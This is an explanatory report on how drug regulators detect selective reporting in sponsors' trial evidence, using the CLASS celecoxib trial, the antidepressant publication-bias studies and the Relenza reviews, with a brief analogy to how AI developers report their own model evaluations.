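# Regulatory review of sponsors' efficacy evidence and access to raw trial data, in medicines and in AI

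## How a trial result reaches a regulator, and where selection can enter

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first convince a regulator that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials that randomly assign each patient to either the new drug or a comparison treatment, which may be an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). The company usually designs, pays for and analyses these trials, and is called their sponsor. The regulator seldom runs a trial itself, so it reviews the sponsor's account.

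Such an account can mislead even if every number in it is correct. A large trial produces far more results than anyone will read, so someone has to choose among them. Selective reporting means choosing which trials, outcomes, patients or time points to show based on their results. Whether a reviewer can detect it depends largely on access to the raw data, the records of each measurement for each patient from which the sponsor computes its averages and tests. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where a model's developer usually also tests it and outside reviewers mostly see summaries. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades and have legal powers, file formats and working routines to address it.

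### One patient's ulcer, from the clinic to the journal

The drug company G.D. Searle ran the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) from September 1998 to March 2000. The trial tested whether celecoxib (Celebrex), a new painkiller for arthritis, caused fewer dangerous ulcers than two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac. James Witter, a medical officer at the FDA, reviewed the results. His public report, *Medical Officer Review* (Witter, 2000), describes several patients, including one listed in the trial's files as case 1029.

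This patient took the first dose of ibuprofen on 4 December 1998, had stomach symptoms the next day and stopped the drug on 6 December. A test found blood in the stool on 9 December, and the patient had an endoscopy on 11 December. The clinic's notes on these events make up the patient record. Anything nobody asks about, tests for or writes down at this stage cannot be recovered later.

Staff at the trial site use the record to fill in a case report form, which holds what the protocol (the trial's written plan) requires and little else. They can make copying errors at this step, and they have to judge which date or word belongs in a box. The form for case 1029 contained a typed summary that dated the first black stools, a sign of bleeding, to 12 December, a week after the first symptoms.

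In CLASS, a committee of four gastroenterologists then decided which suspected events were real ulcer complications, a step that many trials lack. They did not know which drug a patient was taking. In the first six months the sites investigated 1,214 suspected events, and the committee confirmed 35. The committee was independent, but it based its decisions on files that a contractor had written up and the sponsor had forwarded.

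The sponsor's staff next turn the forms into tables, with a row for each measurement and a standard code for each event. Case 1029 was recorded as a type 1C event (black stools with a proven ulcer or large erosion) starting on day 2. A coder can file the same complaint under a severe heading or a mild one, or spread one kind of harm over several headings so that none looks frequent.

Out of the tabulated data, programmers build the analysis dataset, the cleaned and coded file on which the sponsor runs its statistical tests. They add columns that no clinic ever recorded: whether the patient belongs to the analysed group, whether the event counts, what number stands in for a missing one. In CLASS an event counted if it began more than about two days after treatment started and less than about two days after it ended. A later event counted only if it came within two weeks and the committee blamed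 the drug. An onset on day 2 was too early, so case 1029 fell out of the main analysis. An onset on 12 December, six days after the last dose, could have kept it in. One date settled the matter, and only a person with the form in hand could see that there were two. (The rule here took an event away from ibuprofen, which did the sponsor no favours.)

The clinical study report is the sponsor's full written account of a trial, made for regulators. The CLASS report that Witter cites by page is 24,295 pages long, including appendices. It lists 13 complications for ibuprofen in the first six months, or 11 after the exclusions. A report that long can include everything and still make some of it hard to find, because the sponsor decides what goes in the body and what goes in an appendix. The sponsor also condenses its reports into a summary for the whole application, and European regulators have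 long relied mainly on such reports and summaries. A journal article is even shorter, and its authors choose which outcomes and which period to present. Case 1029 appears there, if at all, only as a tiny difference in a percentage.

An outsider can check any of these layers only against one closer to the patient. A statistician who has the analysis dataset can recompute the p-values in the report, but needs the case report form to check whether the dataset has the right date. Checking the form itself requires a visit to the clinic.

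### The forms of selective reporting, and the arithmetic behind them

Most selection in drug trials takes one of these forms.

- Unpublished trials: the sponsor completes several trials and publishes the ones that came out well.
- Switched outcomes: the sponsor planned to judge the trial on one outcome and presents another as the main result.
- Chosen subgroups: the drug fails among all patients, and the report dwells on a group in which it did better, such as women or non-smokers.
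- Pooled trials: the sponsor merges trials or comparison groups, and a good result in one covers a poor result in the other.
- Excluded patients: the analysis leaves out people who entered the trial, for instance those who broke its rules or took too few doses.
- Handling of missing data: many patients drop out, and the analyst has to assume something about what would have happened to them. Different assumptions give different answers.
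- Chosen cut-off dates: the report stops the clock at a point where the drug looks good.

Each of these has honest uses. Two drugs may really differ in only one group of patients, and pooling small trials is often the only way to study a rare harm. But the sponsor needs to make these choices before it knows the results, so trials have an analysis plan. The plan fixes in advance the primary endpoint, which is the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeds or fails, and how the statisticians will test it. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, which removes most of the freedom to exclude people. Plans can change legitimately. Searle amended the CLASS protocols several times, dropping a third comparison drug (naproxen), cutting one protocol from 6,000 patients to 4,000 and extending it by up to three months. According to Witter,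 it made all these changes while the treatment assignments were still secret.

The reason for insisting on one primary endpoint is a piece of probability. By convention, statisticians call a difference significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time between treatments that are in truth equal. A useless drug therefore has a 95% chance of passing one test without a false alarm. If the sponsor tests five independent outcomes, the chance of no false alarm in any of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.77. The chance of at least one is

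1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

If a drug has no effect and each outcome is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% with ten independent outcomes and 64% with twenty. Half of false positives point against the drug, so the chance that five tests produce at least one in its favour is about 12%. Outcomes in the same patients tend to be correlated, which changes these figures, but the chance of a false positive in either direction across five tests cannot exceed 25%. Requiring significance at 1% for each of five independent outcomes lowers that chance to 4.9%, but readers cannot make this correction if they see only the outcome that succeeded.

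### Six months of CLASS, and the rest

CLASS consisted of two trials. Therapeutics Letter, a Canadian drug bulletin, describes them as a 15-month comparison of celecoxib with ibuprofen and a 12-month comparison with diclofenac. Searle had planned from the start to pool the celecoxib patients from both. The trials enrolled 8,059 patients at 386 sites, and 7,968 took at least one dose. Searle called these 7,968 its intention-to-treat population, a slightly loose use of the term because it leaves out the 91 patients who took no dose.

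The primary endpoint was an ulcer complication, meaning bleeding, perforation or a blocked stomach outlet. Searle expected such complications in 0.3% of patients a year on celecoxib and 1.2% on each of the older drugs, which would have produced about 8 events on celecoxib and 32 on the older drugs. The trial ended with 17 and 21.

*Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib vs nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2000, did not report that. It gave the results of the first six months, which 57% of the patients had completed, and concluded that celecoxib caused fewer symptomatic ulcers and ulcer complications combined. Searle had sent the FDA the data for the whole study in June. The table compares the two periods using the numbers from Witter's review, with the older drugs grouped together.

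| Outcome | Celecoxib v older drugs, first six months | p | Celecoxib v older drugs, whole study | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer complications, all patients (primary endpoint) | 11 v 20 | 0.092 | 17 v 21 | 0.450 |
| Ulcer complications, patients not taking aspirin | 5 v 14 | 0.037 | 8 v 14 | 0.185 |
| Complications or symptomatic ulcers, all patients | 30 v 49 | 0.023 | 43 v 62 | 0.040 |

The two groups were almost equal in size (3,987 and 3,981 patients), so the counts can be compared directly. After the sixth month, patients on celecoxib had six further complications and patients on the older drugs had one. Celecoxib's apparent advantage on the primary endpoint had not been significant even at six months, and most of it had disappeared by the end of the study. Searle had also defined a stricter kind of bleeding event for a co-primary analysis. By that definition, there were 17 events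 on celecoxib and 14 on the older drugs over the whole study, though nobody tested the difference statistically.

On the wider outcome, which adds symptomatic ulcers that had not bled or perforated, celecoxib kept a significant lead to the end. This was a hard test, because celecoxib was given at two to four times its labelled doses and its rivals at ordinary doses. But the lead came from the comparison with ibuprofen. Witter's tables contain 24 tests under the main counting rule, covering two outcomes, two periods, results with and without the aspirin users, and three comparisons (ibuprofen, diclofenac, and both together). Eleven reached significance, and chance alone would produce about one, so celecoxib probably did have an advantage over ibuprofen. None of the eleven concerned the primary endpoint in all patients, and none compared celecoxib with diclofenac alone. A pooled figure for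 "the older drugs" hides the difference between the ibuprofen and diclofenac results. Witter also noted that nobody had defined the subgroup in the aspirin result in advance as an endpoint.

Searle ended its analysis at six months partly because an earlier trial of the same question had lasted that long. Its main argument was about dropouts. In the diclofenac group, 9.6% of patients left because of moderate or severe stomach trouble, compared with 7.5% on celecoxib. If the patients most prone to ulcers had left early, the company argued, the results from those who remained would make the older drugs look safer than they were. When Searle added its estimate of the complications that the patients who left would have had, the p-value for the comparison with diclofenac over the whole study fell from 0.640 to 0.044.

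Witter took the argument seriously but did not accept it. Total withdrawals were highest on ibuprofen, yet ibuprofen was the drug that celecoxib beat. He also rechecked the case summaries. Searle had counted 5 of the 17 celecoxib patients with complications as having had relevant stomach symptoms. Witter counted symptoms of any severity and found 12, which suggested that dropouts were removing at-risk patients from the celecoxib group too. His recount is rough, because he widened the definition only for patients with complications, which inflates his ratios. But it shows how much the adjustment depended on one definition. He wrote that a new trial designed for the purpose would be one way to answer the question.

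The published version reached doctors well before the criticisms did. Therapeutics Letter summarised it for them in February 2001, then had to revise its reading when the FDA put its own reviews online shortly afterwards. A newspaper report followed that summer, and *JAMA* published two critical letters in November. Worldwide sales of celecoxib passed $3.1 billion that year. In *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (*BMJ*, 2002), Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe complained that the trial had been widely cited and distributed while the criticisms received much less publicity.

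The company, by then part of Pharmacia, replied in *Pharmacia's response to editorial* (Geis, 2002) that the design, analyses and outcome definitions were all fixed beforehand, and that the authors had reviewed all the data before deciding on the six-month analyses. The second claim weakens the first. People who choose a cut-off after seeing the full results may have a sound medical reason, but readers cannot tell unless they see the other results as well. Witter describes the separate six-month analysis as a modification by the sponsor.

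The FDA's knowledge reached the public in this case because the agency published its review. Journals still do not routinely print such reviews. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) reports a proposal from cancer researchers in Beijing that regulators post their reviews of trial data on academic platforms, next to the sponsors' publications.

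### What a sponsor must hand over

The FDA could compare six months with the whole study because US law gave it access to both. Congress set the basic standard in 1962, when it required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their drugs work. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations, which are essentially studies with a clear purpose, a valid comparison group, precautions against bias and a suitable analysis. The FDA interpreted the law as requiring two such trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

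Two trials give strong protection against luck. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of such results in two independent trials. Since 1997, the law has also allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 the FDA made this its default. Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They accept confirmatory evidence such as knowledge of the drug's mechanism, animal models, results for related diseases or data from ordinary medical practice.

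Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs changed its policy under an unchanged statute. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former FDA officials had doubts about how the agency developed and announced the change. The FDA then issued revised draft guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets it as widening the circumstances in which one trial is enough. With only one trial, there is no second result that could contradict a selective account of the first, so more depends on the review of its data.

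The rules on what goes into an application stand in title 21, section 314.50, of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the text of July 2026, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application), the sponsor must supply:

- reports of all investigations of the drug that it sponsored, and any other relevant information it has obtained, unpublished papers included;
- for each relevant controlled trial, the protocol and a description of the statistical analyses, or, if nobody has analysed the trial in detail (because it stopped early, for instance), the protocol and a brief description of its results and status;
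- tabulations with the data on each patient in each adequate and well-controlled study, apart from any that the FDA agrees beforehand are irrelevant;
- the case report form of every patient who died or who left a trial because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone blamed the drug, and including patients on placebo.

The sponsor must provide further forms and tabulations if the FDA requests them. A sponsor that takes more than 30 days to do so risks a longer review, which would leave its drug less time on the market. The FDA can also refuse to file an application, in which case it does not start the review. *Good Review Practice* (2013, last revised October 2025), an FDA manual, sets out the procedure for refusing.

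These duties limit the forms of selection listed earlier. A sponsor that doesn't publish a failed trial must still include it in the application. It can present a favourable subgroup or cut-off, but must supply the raw data from which a reviewer can compute the unfavourable one. Case report forms are the weak point, because the FDA receives only some of them automatically and reviewers who suspect a problem with the rest have to request them.

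The format matters almost as much as the content, because a reviewer cannot rerun an analysis from 24,295 pages of paper. The regulation still permits an archival copy on paper, but section 745A(a) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to insist on electronic files in a format it specifies. On that basis, the FDA requires standardised data for trials that began after 17 December 2016. Tabulated data follow a standard called SDTM and analysis datasets follow one called ADaM, so that a column means the same thing in every company's files. A guide for reviewers accompanies the data. A sample, *Analysis Data Reviewer's Guide*, lists the version of each standard and states which tabulated data the programmers used to derive the analysis datasets, so that a reader can trace a number back to those data.

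### What the FDA's statistician does with the data

Several specialists review an application. For CLASS, a statistician and experts on the heart, kidneys and gut wrote reviews in addition to Witter's. The statistician's work is the most relevant to selection, and Pharmaceutical Market Europe (2022) describes it as "an independent, rigorous, statistical analysis" of the submitted data. These reviewers have usually followed the drug since its early trials, when the sponsor was still submitting plans, so they may know the protocol before there are any results.

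The reviewer starts with documents. According to slides presenting the FDA side at a meeting of PharmaSUG (2023), a society of programmers in the drug industry, reviewers usually read the data guides first, and sponsors are asked to submit any program that a footnote in the report cites. The protocol and analysis plan set out what the sponsor promised to test. For every amendment, the reviewer then asks whether the change came before or after anyone could have seen results. FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005, revised 2012) lists things that can spoil a trial, including a primary endpoint that changed midway, unplanned looks at the data, many dropouts, poor substitutes for missing values, and too many tests.

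Next the reviewer reproduces the primary result by running the planned test on the sponsor's analysis dataset and, where there is doubt, rebuilding that dataset from the tabulated data. If the numbers differ from those in the study report, the sponsor has to explain why. If they agree, the sponsor's arithmetic is right, but the result may still have been selectively reported. For example, every figure in the six-month analysis of CLASS could be reproduced.

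More often, reviewers find the problem by varying the assumptions. Under the template, they should describe the sponsor's methods and their own alternatives, with reasons. A reviewer can assume that dropouts did worse than the sponsor supposed, put excluded patients back, split a pooled group, or extend the analysis to the last day of the trial. A robust result holds under all reasonable versions of the analysis, so one that needs a particular version deserves suspicion. The template also includes instructions to weigh well-controlled trials that showed no effect and to take care when pooling studies.

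Reviewers can then test how far the result depends on single sites. They recompute the result leaving out one site at a time, and they look for sites with implausibly good results, too few adverse events or data that vary too little. Some large trials depend on single sites more than others. CLASS had 38 counted complications across 386 sites, so at least 348 sites had none, and an error at one of the others could noticeably shift the totals.

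These checks help the FDA choose sites for inspection. It cannot visit hundreds of clinics, so it tends to pick those that enrolled many patients, influenced the result or look odd in the data. Inspectors compare the submitted data with the clinic's own records. An agency can also read each patient's case report forms, which is slow but can reveal information that no dataset contains.

Under the template, the statistician states clearly how strong the evidence is for the sponsor's proposed claims, especially those for the label. The statistician does not decide whether to approve the drug and may not make a recommendation. In CLASS, the sponsor wanted a milder ulcer warning on the label. Witter concluded that, on the primary endpoint, celecoxib had not shown statistical superiority to either older drug, or to the two combined, at any point in the trial.

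## Antidepressants: the trials the FDA saw and the trials that were published

In CLASS, doctors knew that the trial existed but did not see the results from its later months. When a sponsor does not publish a trial at all, readers have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. To measure how often this happens, a researcher needs a list of trials compiled regardless of their results. The FDA's files come close to being such a list for medicines approved in the United States.

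Erick Turner of Oregon Health and Science University had been a medical reviewer at the FDA. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

### Matching trials to articles

The FDA approved the 12 drugs between 1987 and 2004. It had posted its reviews of the four newest on its website. For the other eight, the team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. From the reviews, the team listed every randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of short-term treatment for depression, excluding doses that the FDA had not approved. There were 74 trials, with 12,564 patients.

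The team recorded the FDA's judgement of each trial's result on the primary endpoint. The FDA considered 38 trials positive and 24 negative. The team labelled the remaining 12 questionable. In most of these, either the drug had missed the primary endpoint but done well on several secondary ones, or the trial had failed as a test, typically because an established drug in the same trial had not beaten placebo either.

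The team then searched for articles in PubMed, the Cochrane register of trials and the reference lists of review articles. If it found none, it phoned or emailed the sponsor, and finally sent a certified letter with a deadline. It matched articles to trials by drug, dose, number of patients, comparison drug, duration and lead investigator. Few articles identified their primary endpoint, so the team used the first comparison with placebo in the results section, reasoning that readers would take it for the main finding.

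### How 51% became 94%

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those, or 94%, looked positive. These 48 included 11 that the FDA had not judged positive.

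Missing trials and favourable write-ups contributed about equally to the gap. Without the 23 trials that had no article, 51 remain, of which the FDA considered 37 (73%) positive. The 11 favourable write-ups account for the rest of the gap. Nine of them omitted the non-significant result on the planned primary endpoint, and the other two reported it below a positive result. A doctor reading one of these articles could not have distinguished it from an honest report of a successful trial.

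The count of unpublished trials needs a qualification, because the team excluded articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later study of the same 74 trials, counted 32 without an article of their own but found 23 of these in pooled articles, leaving only nine that had never been published. Still, only 12% of the pooled articles addressed the original question of whether the drug beat placebo, and they gave individual results on that question for just 22% of the trials that appeared nowhere else. Two duloxetine trials appeared in 44 and 36 pooled articles, so a trial's main result can be hard to find even when many articles include the trial.

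### The size of the benefit

Counting positive trials doesn't measure how well a drug works, so the team calculated an effect size. This is the difference between the average results on drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

Across all 74 trials, the FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.31. The journal articles gave 0.41, which is 32% higher. Turner and colleagues found that the effect size was inflated in the journal articles for all 12 drugs, though the amount varied widely.

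| Drug | FDA data | Journal articles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefazodone | 0.26 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Sertraline | 0.26 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 61% |
| Bupropion, sustained release | 0.17 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Paroxetine | 0.42 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Duloxetine | 0.30 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Venlafaxine | 0.40 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Venlafaxine, extended release | 0.40 | 0.51 | 27% |
| Citalopram | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
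| Escitalopram | 0.31 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Paroxetine, controlled release | 0.32 | 0.36 | 11% |

Fluoxetine and controlled-release paroxetine had no unpublished trials, so the inflation in their effect sizes came entirely from how the articles reported the trials. At the other extreme, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* puts the share of trials with unpublished results at 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion. Across all the drugs, the FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.37 for trials that had articles and 0.15 for those that did not. Leaving out the trials without articles therefore explains the rise from 0.31 to 0.37, and selective reporting inside the articles explains most of the remaining rise to 0.41.

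When the team combined all the FDA's data on each drug, published or not, every drug still beat placebo. The FDA's 51% success rate is roughly what one would expect from drugs with a real but modest effect, tested in rather small trials. The median trial had about 148 patients. If they were split equally between placebo and a drug with a true effect size of 0.31, the trial would reach significance a little under half the time. The 94% success rate in the published literature is implausibly high for such trials.

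The inflation also misleads researchers who plan new trials. A trial needs about 190 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, but about 330 for an effect of 0.31. A team that relied on the published effect and enrolled 190 would have only about a 56% chance of success, and if the trial failed, it would probably go unpublished too.

### The newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, applied much the same method as Turner's earlier study to the four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013: desvenlafaxine, vilazodone, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine. The drugs had been tested in 30 trials with 13,747 patients.

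The FDA again considered half the trials positive, 15 of 30, and all 15 had articles that agreed. Seven of the other 15 (47%) had articles that openly reported the failure, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the new paper's count. Six had no article, and the last two appeared only in a joint article that presented them as a success. A reader of the journals would have seen 24 of the 30 trials, 17 of them (71%) apparently positive. That still overstates the drugs' success, but much less than the 94% for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

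The improvement was uneven. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the sponsors had published every trial, including five failures, and the published results matched the FDA's data almost exactly. Vilazodone had two positive trials and five negative ones, and only the positive ones were published. Its effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals. The overall inflation disappeared when the team included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but that comparison favors sponsors because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so the restriction removes many of the disappointing results.

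The joint article on two trials of desvenlafaxine shows how much the handling of missing data can matter. The planned method used each dropout's last recorded score in place of the missing ones. The article instead used a statistical model that estimates the missing scores from the available ones, and it reported a significant benefit for the two trials combined. Turner's team pooled the trials using the results in the FDA's review and found a non-significant effect of 0.10 (p = 0.27). Many statisticians prefer the newer model, so the choice was defensible. But the favourable result was in the abstract, while the non-significant results of the separate trials did not appear until the fifth page of the results.

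The rules on registering and reporting trials changed between the two groups of drugs. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that sponsors had registered publicly in advance, and in 2007 Congress required many trials to be registered and ordered a public database of results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably helped, though lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have had the same effect without them. Enforcement has been weak, and by the time of the 2022 paper the US government had collected none of the more than $5 billion in fines that had accrued for missing results. The newest drug in the study dates from 2013, so the study cannot show whether reporting has improved further since then.

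### Why the FDA had the whole list, and what that did not achieve

Before testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States, a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. It must also submit the protocol of each new trial before starting it. Nobody knows the result at that point, so the result cannot influence whether the FDA learns of the trial. When the sponsor applies for approval years later, the FDA can compare the trials in the application with the protocols on file, and the reported endpoints with the planned ones. Trials held entirely abroad may need no advance notice, so for those the FDA relies more on the sponsor's duty to report every investigation. AI developers can usually test a model without notifying anyone first, which is a weakness of public AI leaderboards.

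With a complete list of trials, the regulator can tell if any are missing. To check that the sponsor analysed a trial correctly, someone also has to reanalyse its raw data, as FDA reviewers did with the flu drug Relenza.

A drug with many failed trials could still reach the market. The FDA usually required two positive trials, and no fixed number of negative ones ruled out approval. It approved vilazodone with two positive trials out of seven. A drug that doesn't work has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding in two trials out of two, but about a 1 in 80 chance of succeeding in at least two out of seven. Its chance of at least one success in seven is 16%, which matters now that the FDA requires only one trial by default. It is therefore more important for reviewers to know about failed trials when fewer successes are required.

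Doctors mostly relied on journals. The FDA had judged all 74 older trials, but for most of the drugs, outsiders had to file a records request to learn how. Even when a review was on the agency's website, only people who thought to look there saw it. The regulator could therefore reach a sound decision on the full evidence while doctors overestimated how well the drug worked.

### Who kept the failures out of the journals?

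Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had failed to submit manuscripts or journals had rejected them, and both may have happened, so they did not accuse the sponsors of suppressing the missing trials. Journal editors like clear findings, and a company may reasonably give up on a negative paper after two rejections. Flaws in some trials may also have made them poor candidates for publication. Turner's team answered that well-funded companies had run these trials to international guidelines and owed the volunteers a public reason for not publishing.

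Journals are probably only partly to blame. In 11 articles, authors hid a failed primary endpoint, and editors' preferences would explain this only if the authors did it to get published. Journals also accepted all five failed trials of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, so by then a negative result did not always prevent publication. One remedy that would work whoever is responsible is Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision on publication before the study starts. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

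### The refusal letters

Turner's two studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved. When the agency decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential, and sponsors decided what to disclose. Josh Morrison, president of the non-profit 1Day Sooner, recounts the history in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026). In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the press releases that followed and found that the companies had mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for refusal, or 14%. In 2010, an FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters, but the proposal had no effect. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the agency, also decided against publishing them. He said afterwards that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them, not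 the industry's objections.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) notes that every letter concerned a product the agency had since approved, and that most were already public in the approval files. The larger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics* reports that in roughly two dozen cases this was the first public sign that an application existed. The agency has also released older letters, including its 2002 refusal of the antidepressant gepirone, which it approved in 2023.

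The letters reveal some of the evidence that Turner's method could not reach, but they contain much less than a full review. The FDA redacts commercial secrets, and a letter describes the problems that blocked approval rather than every trial and its result. Many letters have little to do with efficacy. BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* (2026) cites an analysis by the bank Jefferies in which more than half of the refusals involved manufacturing. Sponsors may also dispute the FDA's interpretation. Capricor, whose cell therapy for a muscle disease was rejected, said that the FDA had misinterpreted its efficacy data and that it had received no warning of publication.

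The policy's legal basis is also uncertain. FDA regulations treat the existence of an unannounced application as confidential, and in April 2026 a law firm petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed company to stop publishing the letters, or at least to give sponsors notice and ten days to object. The FDA then paused the releases. It confirmed the pause in July to Fierce Biotech (*FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*) and posted 14 more letters within days. The agency has proposed a rule to remove the presumption of confidentiality and asked Congress for explicit authority. In October it restated its commitment to openness about its decisions in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). Six weeks later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to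 have stopped again.

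## Relenza: the same trials reviewed with and without the raw data

In the antidepressant cases, the FDA had a full list of trials and doctors did not. With the flu drug Relenza, American and European regulators both had all the important trials. Their reviewers considered the same three main trials, and both approved the drug in 1999, but they then approved labels that contradict each other. (A label is the official text on what a drug does, and it limits what the company may claim in its advertising.) Relenza reduces complications of flu such as bronchitis according to the European label, but has no consistent effect on them according to the US label.

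Mulinari and Davis (2017), in *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice*, looked for the reason in the regulators' own files. They downloaded the FDA's reviews from its website and used Sweden's public records law to obtain the Swedish Medical Products Agency's (MPA) reviews and the material the sponsor, Glaxo Wellcome, had sent it. The Swedish files matter because Relenza entered the European Union through a procedure in which one country's agency, in this case the MPA, assesses a drug and the others decide whether to accept its assessment.

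The FDA gave the application to a team that included a statistician, Michael Elashoff, and a medical reviewer, Barbara Styrt. They ran their own analyses of the raw data and read protocols and case report forms. At the MPA, one infectious disease specialist, Ingrid Uhnoo, assessed the clinical evidence, relying largely on Glaxo Wellcome's tables and reports. The MPA did not generally reanalyse sponsors' data or involve a statistician in the first review, though one sat on the board that checked all its assessments. Uhnoo may also have had more to read. The company wanted Swedish approval for preventing flu as well as treating it, so it sent the MPA seven prevention trials and the FDA only one.

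### Three trials, and the largest one failed

The company ran its three pivotal trials, on which approval mainly depended, in the 1997/98 flu season. People could enter if they had a fever or felt feverish, and had at least two of headache, muscle pain, cough and sore throat. They could take as much paracetamol and cough suppressant as they liked. The primary endpoint was the time until the fever had gone and the other symptoms were mild or absent, and had stayed that way for 24 hours.

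The table gives the median time, by which half the patients had recovered, for everyone who entered.

| Trial | Patients | Placebo (days) | Relenza (days) | Benefit (days) | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere | 455 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.25 | 0.011 |
| Europe | 356 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 to 3.5 | < 0.001 |
| North America | 777 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.0 | 0.228 |

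A small trial can miss a real benefit by chance. The North American trial had almost half of all the patients, so it had the best chance of detecting a benefit, but its result was compatible with no benefit.

Other infections cause the same symptoms as flu, and tests found the influenza virus in only 71% to 77% of these patients, depending on the trial. Among infected patients, the benefit was 1.5 days in the Southern Hemisphere (p = 0.004), 2.5 days in Europe (p < 0.001) and 1.0 day in North America (p = 0.078). Glaxo Wellcome argued that these results were the true measure of the drug's efficacy, and Styrt and Uhnoo agreed, because Relenza acts only on the influenza virus.

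Elashoff objected to focusing on infected patients. Doctors at the time had no suitable quick test and prescribed on symptoms, so he expected fewer than 20% of the people who took Relenza in practice to have flu. Mulinari and Davis mention a figure of about 15%. If infected patients gain 1.5 days and the rest gain nothing, the average benefit at 15% is less than a quarter of a day. This is only a rough estimate, because medians can't be averaged this way. Elashoff's clinical colleagues did not take up his objection, and the FDA's review centred on infected patients, as the MPA's did. Both agencies departed from the intention-to-treat principle on the question that mattered most to an ordinary patient, and the FDA did so even though it had all the data.

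### What pooling does to a failed trial

Glaxo Wellcome offered to merge the results of the three trials. The effect of doing so is easiest to see in a weighted average, in which each trial counts in proportion to its size:

(455 × 1.5 + 356 × 2.5 + 777 × 0.5) ÷ 1,588 ≈ 1.2 days.

This is only an illustration, because the median of a merged group is not the average of the separate medians. The company's actual pooled analysis gave 1.0 day for all patients and 1.5 days for infected ones, both statistically significant. A reader who sees only a pooled figure cannot tell whether three trials each found a benefit of about a day or two succeeded and the largest failed. The merged group is also bigger than any single trial, so the pooled result looks more certain than the separate ones, even though the trials disagree.

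Pooling makes sense when trials measure the same thing. Several small trials with results in the same direction can together establish an effect that none could establish alone. The FDA turned down the offer early on because its reviewers had checked whether Relenza's trials measured the same thing and concluded that they did not.

Elashoff tested whether the drug's benefit differed between trials by more than chance would explain (an interaction between treatment and trial), and found that it did. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals supports his finding for all patients. If the drug had the same effect in every trial, results this far apart would occur about 3% of the time. For infected patients alone, the figure is about 20%, which is weak evidence of a difference. Judging from the summary figures, the statistical case against pooling was therefore less clear in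 the group both agencies relied on, though a reviewer with the raw data can run a more precise test.

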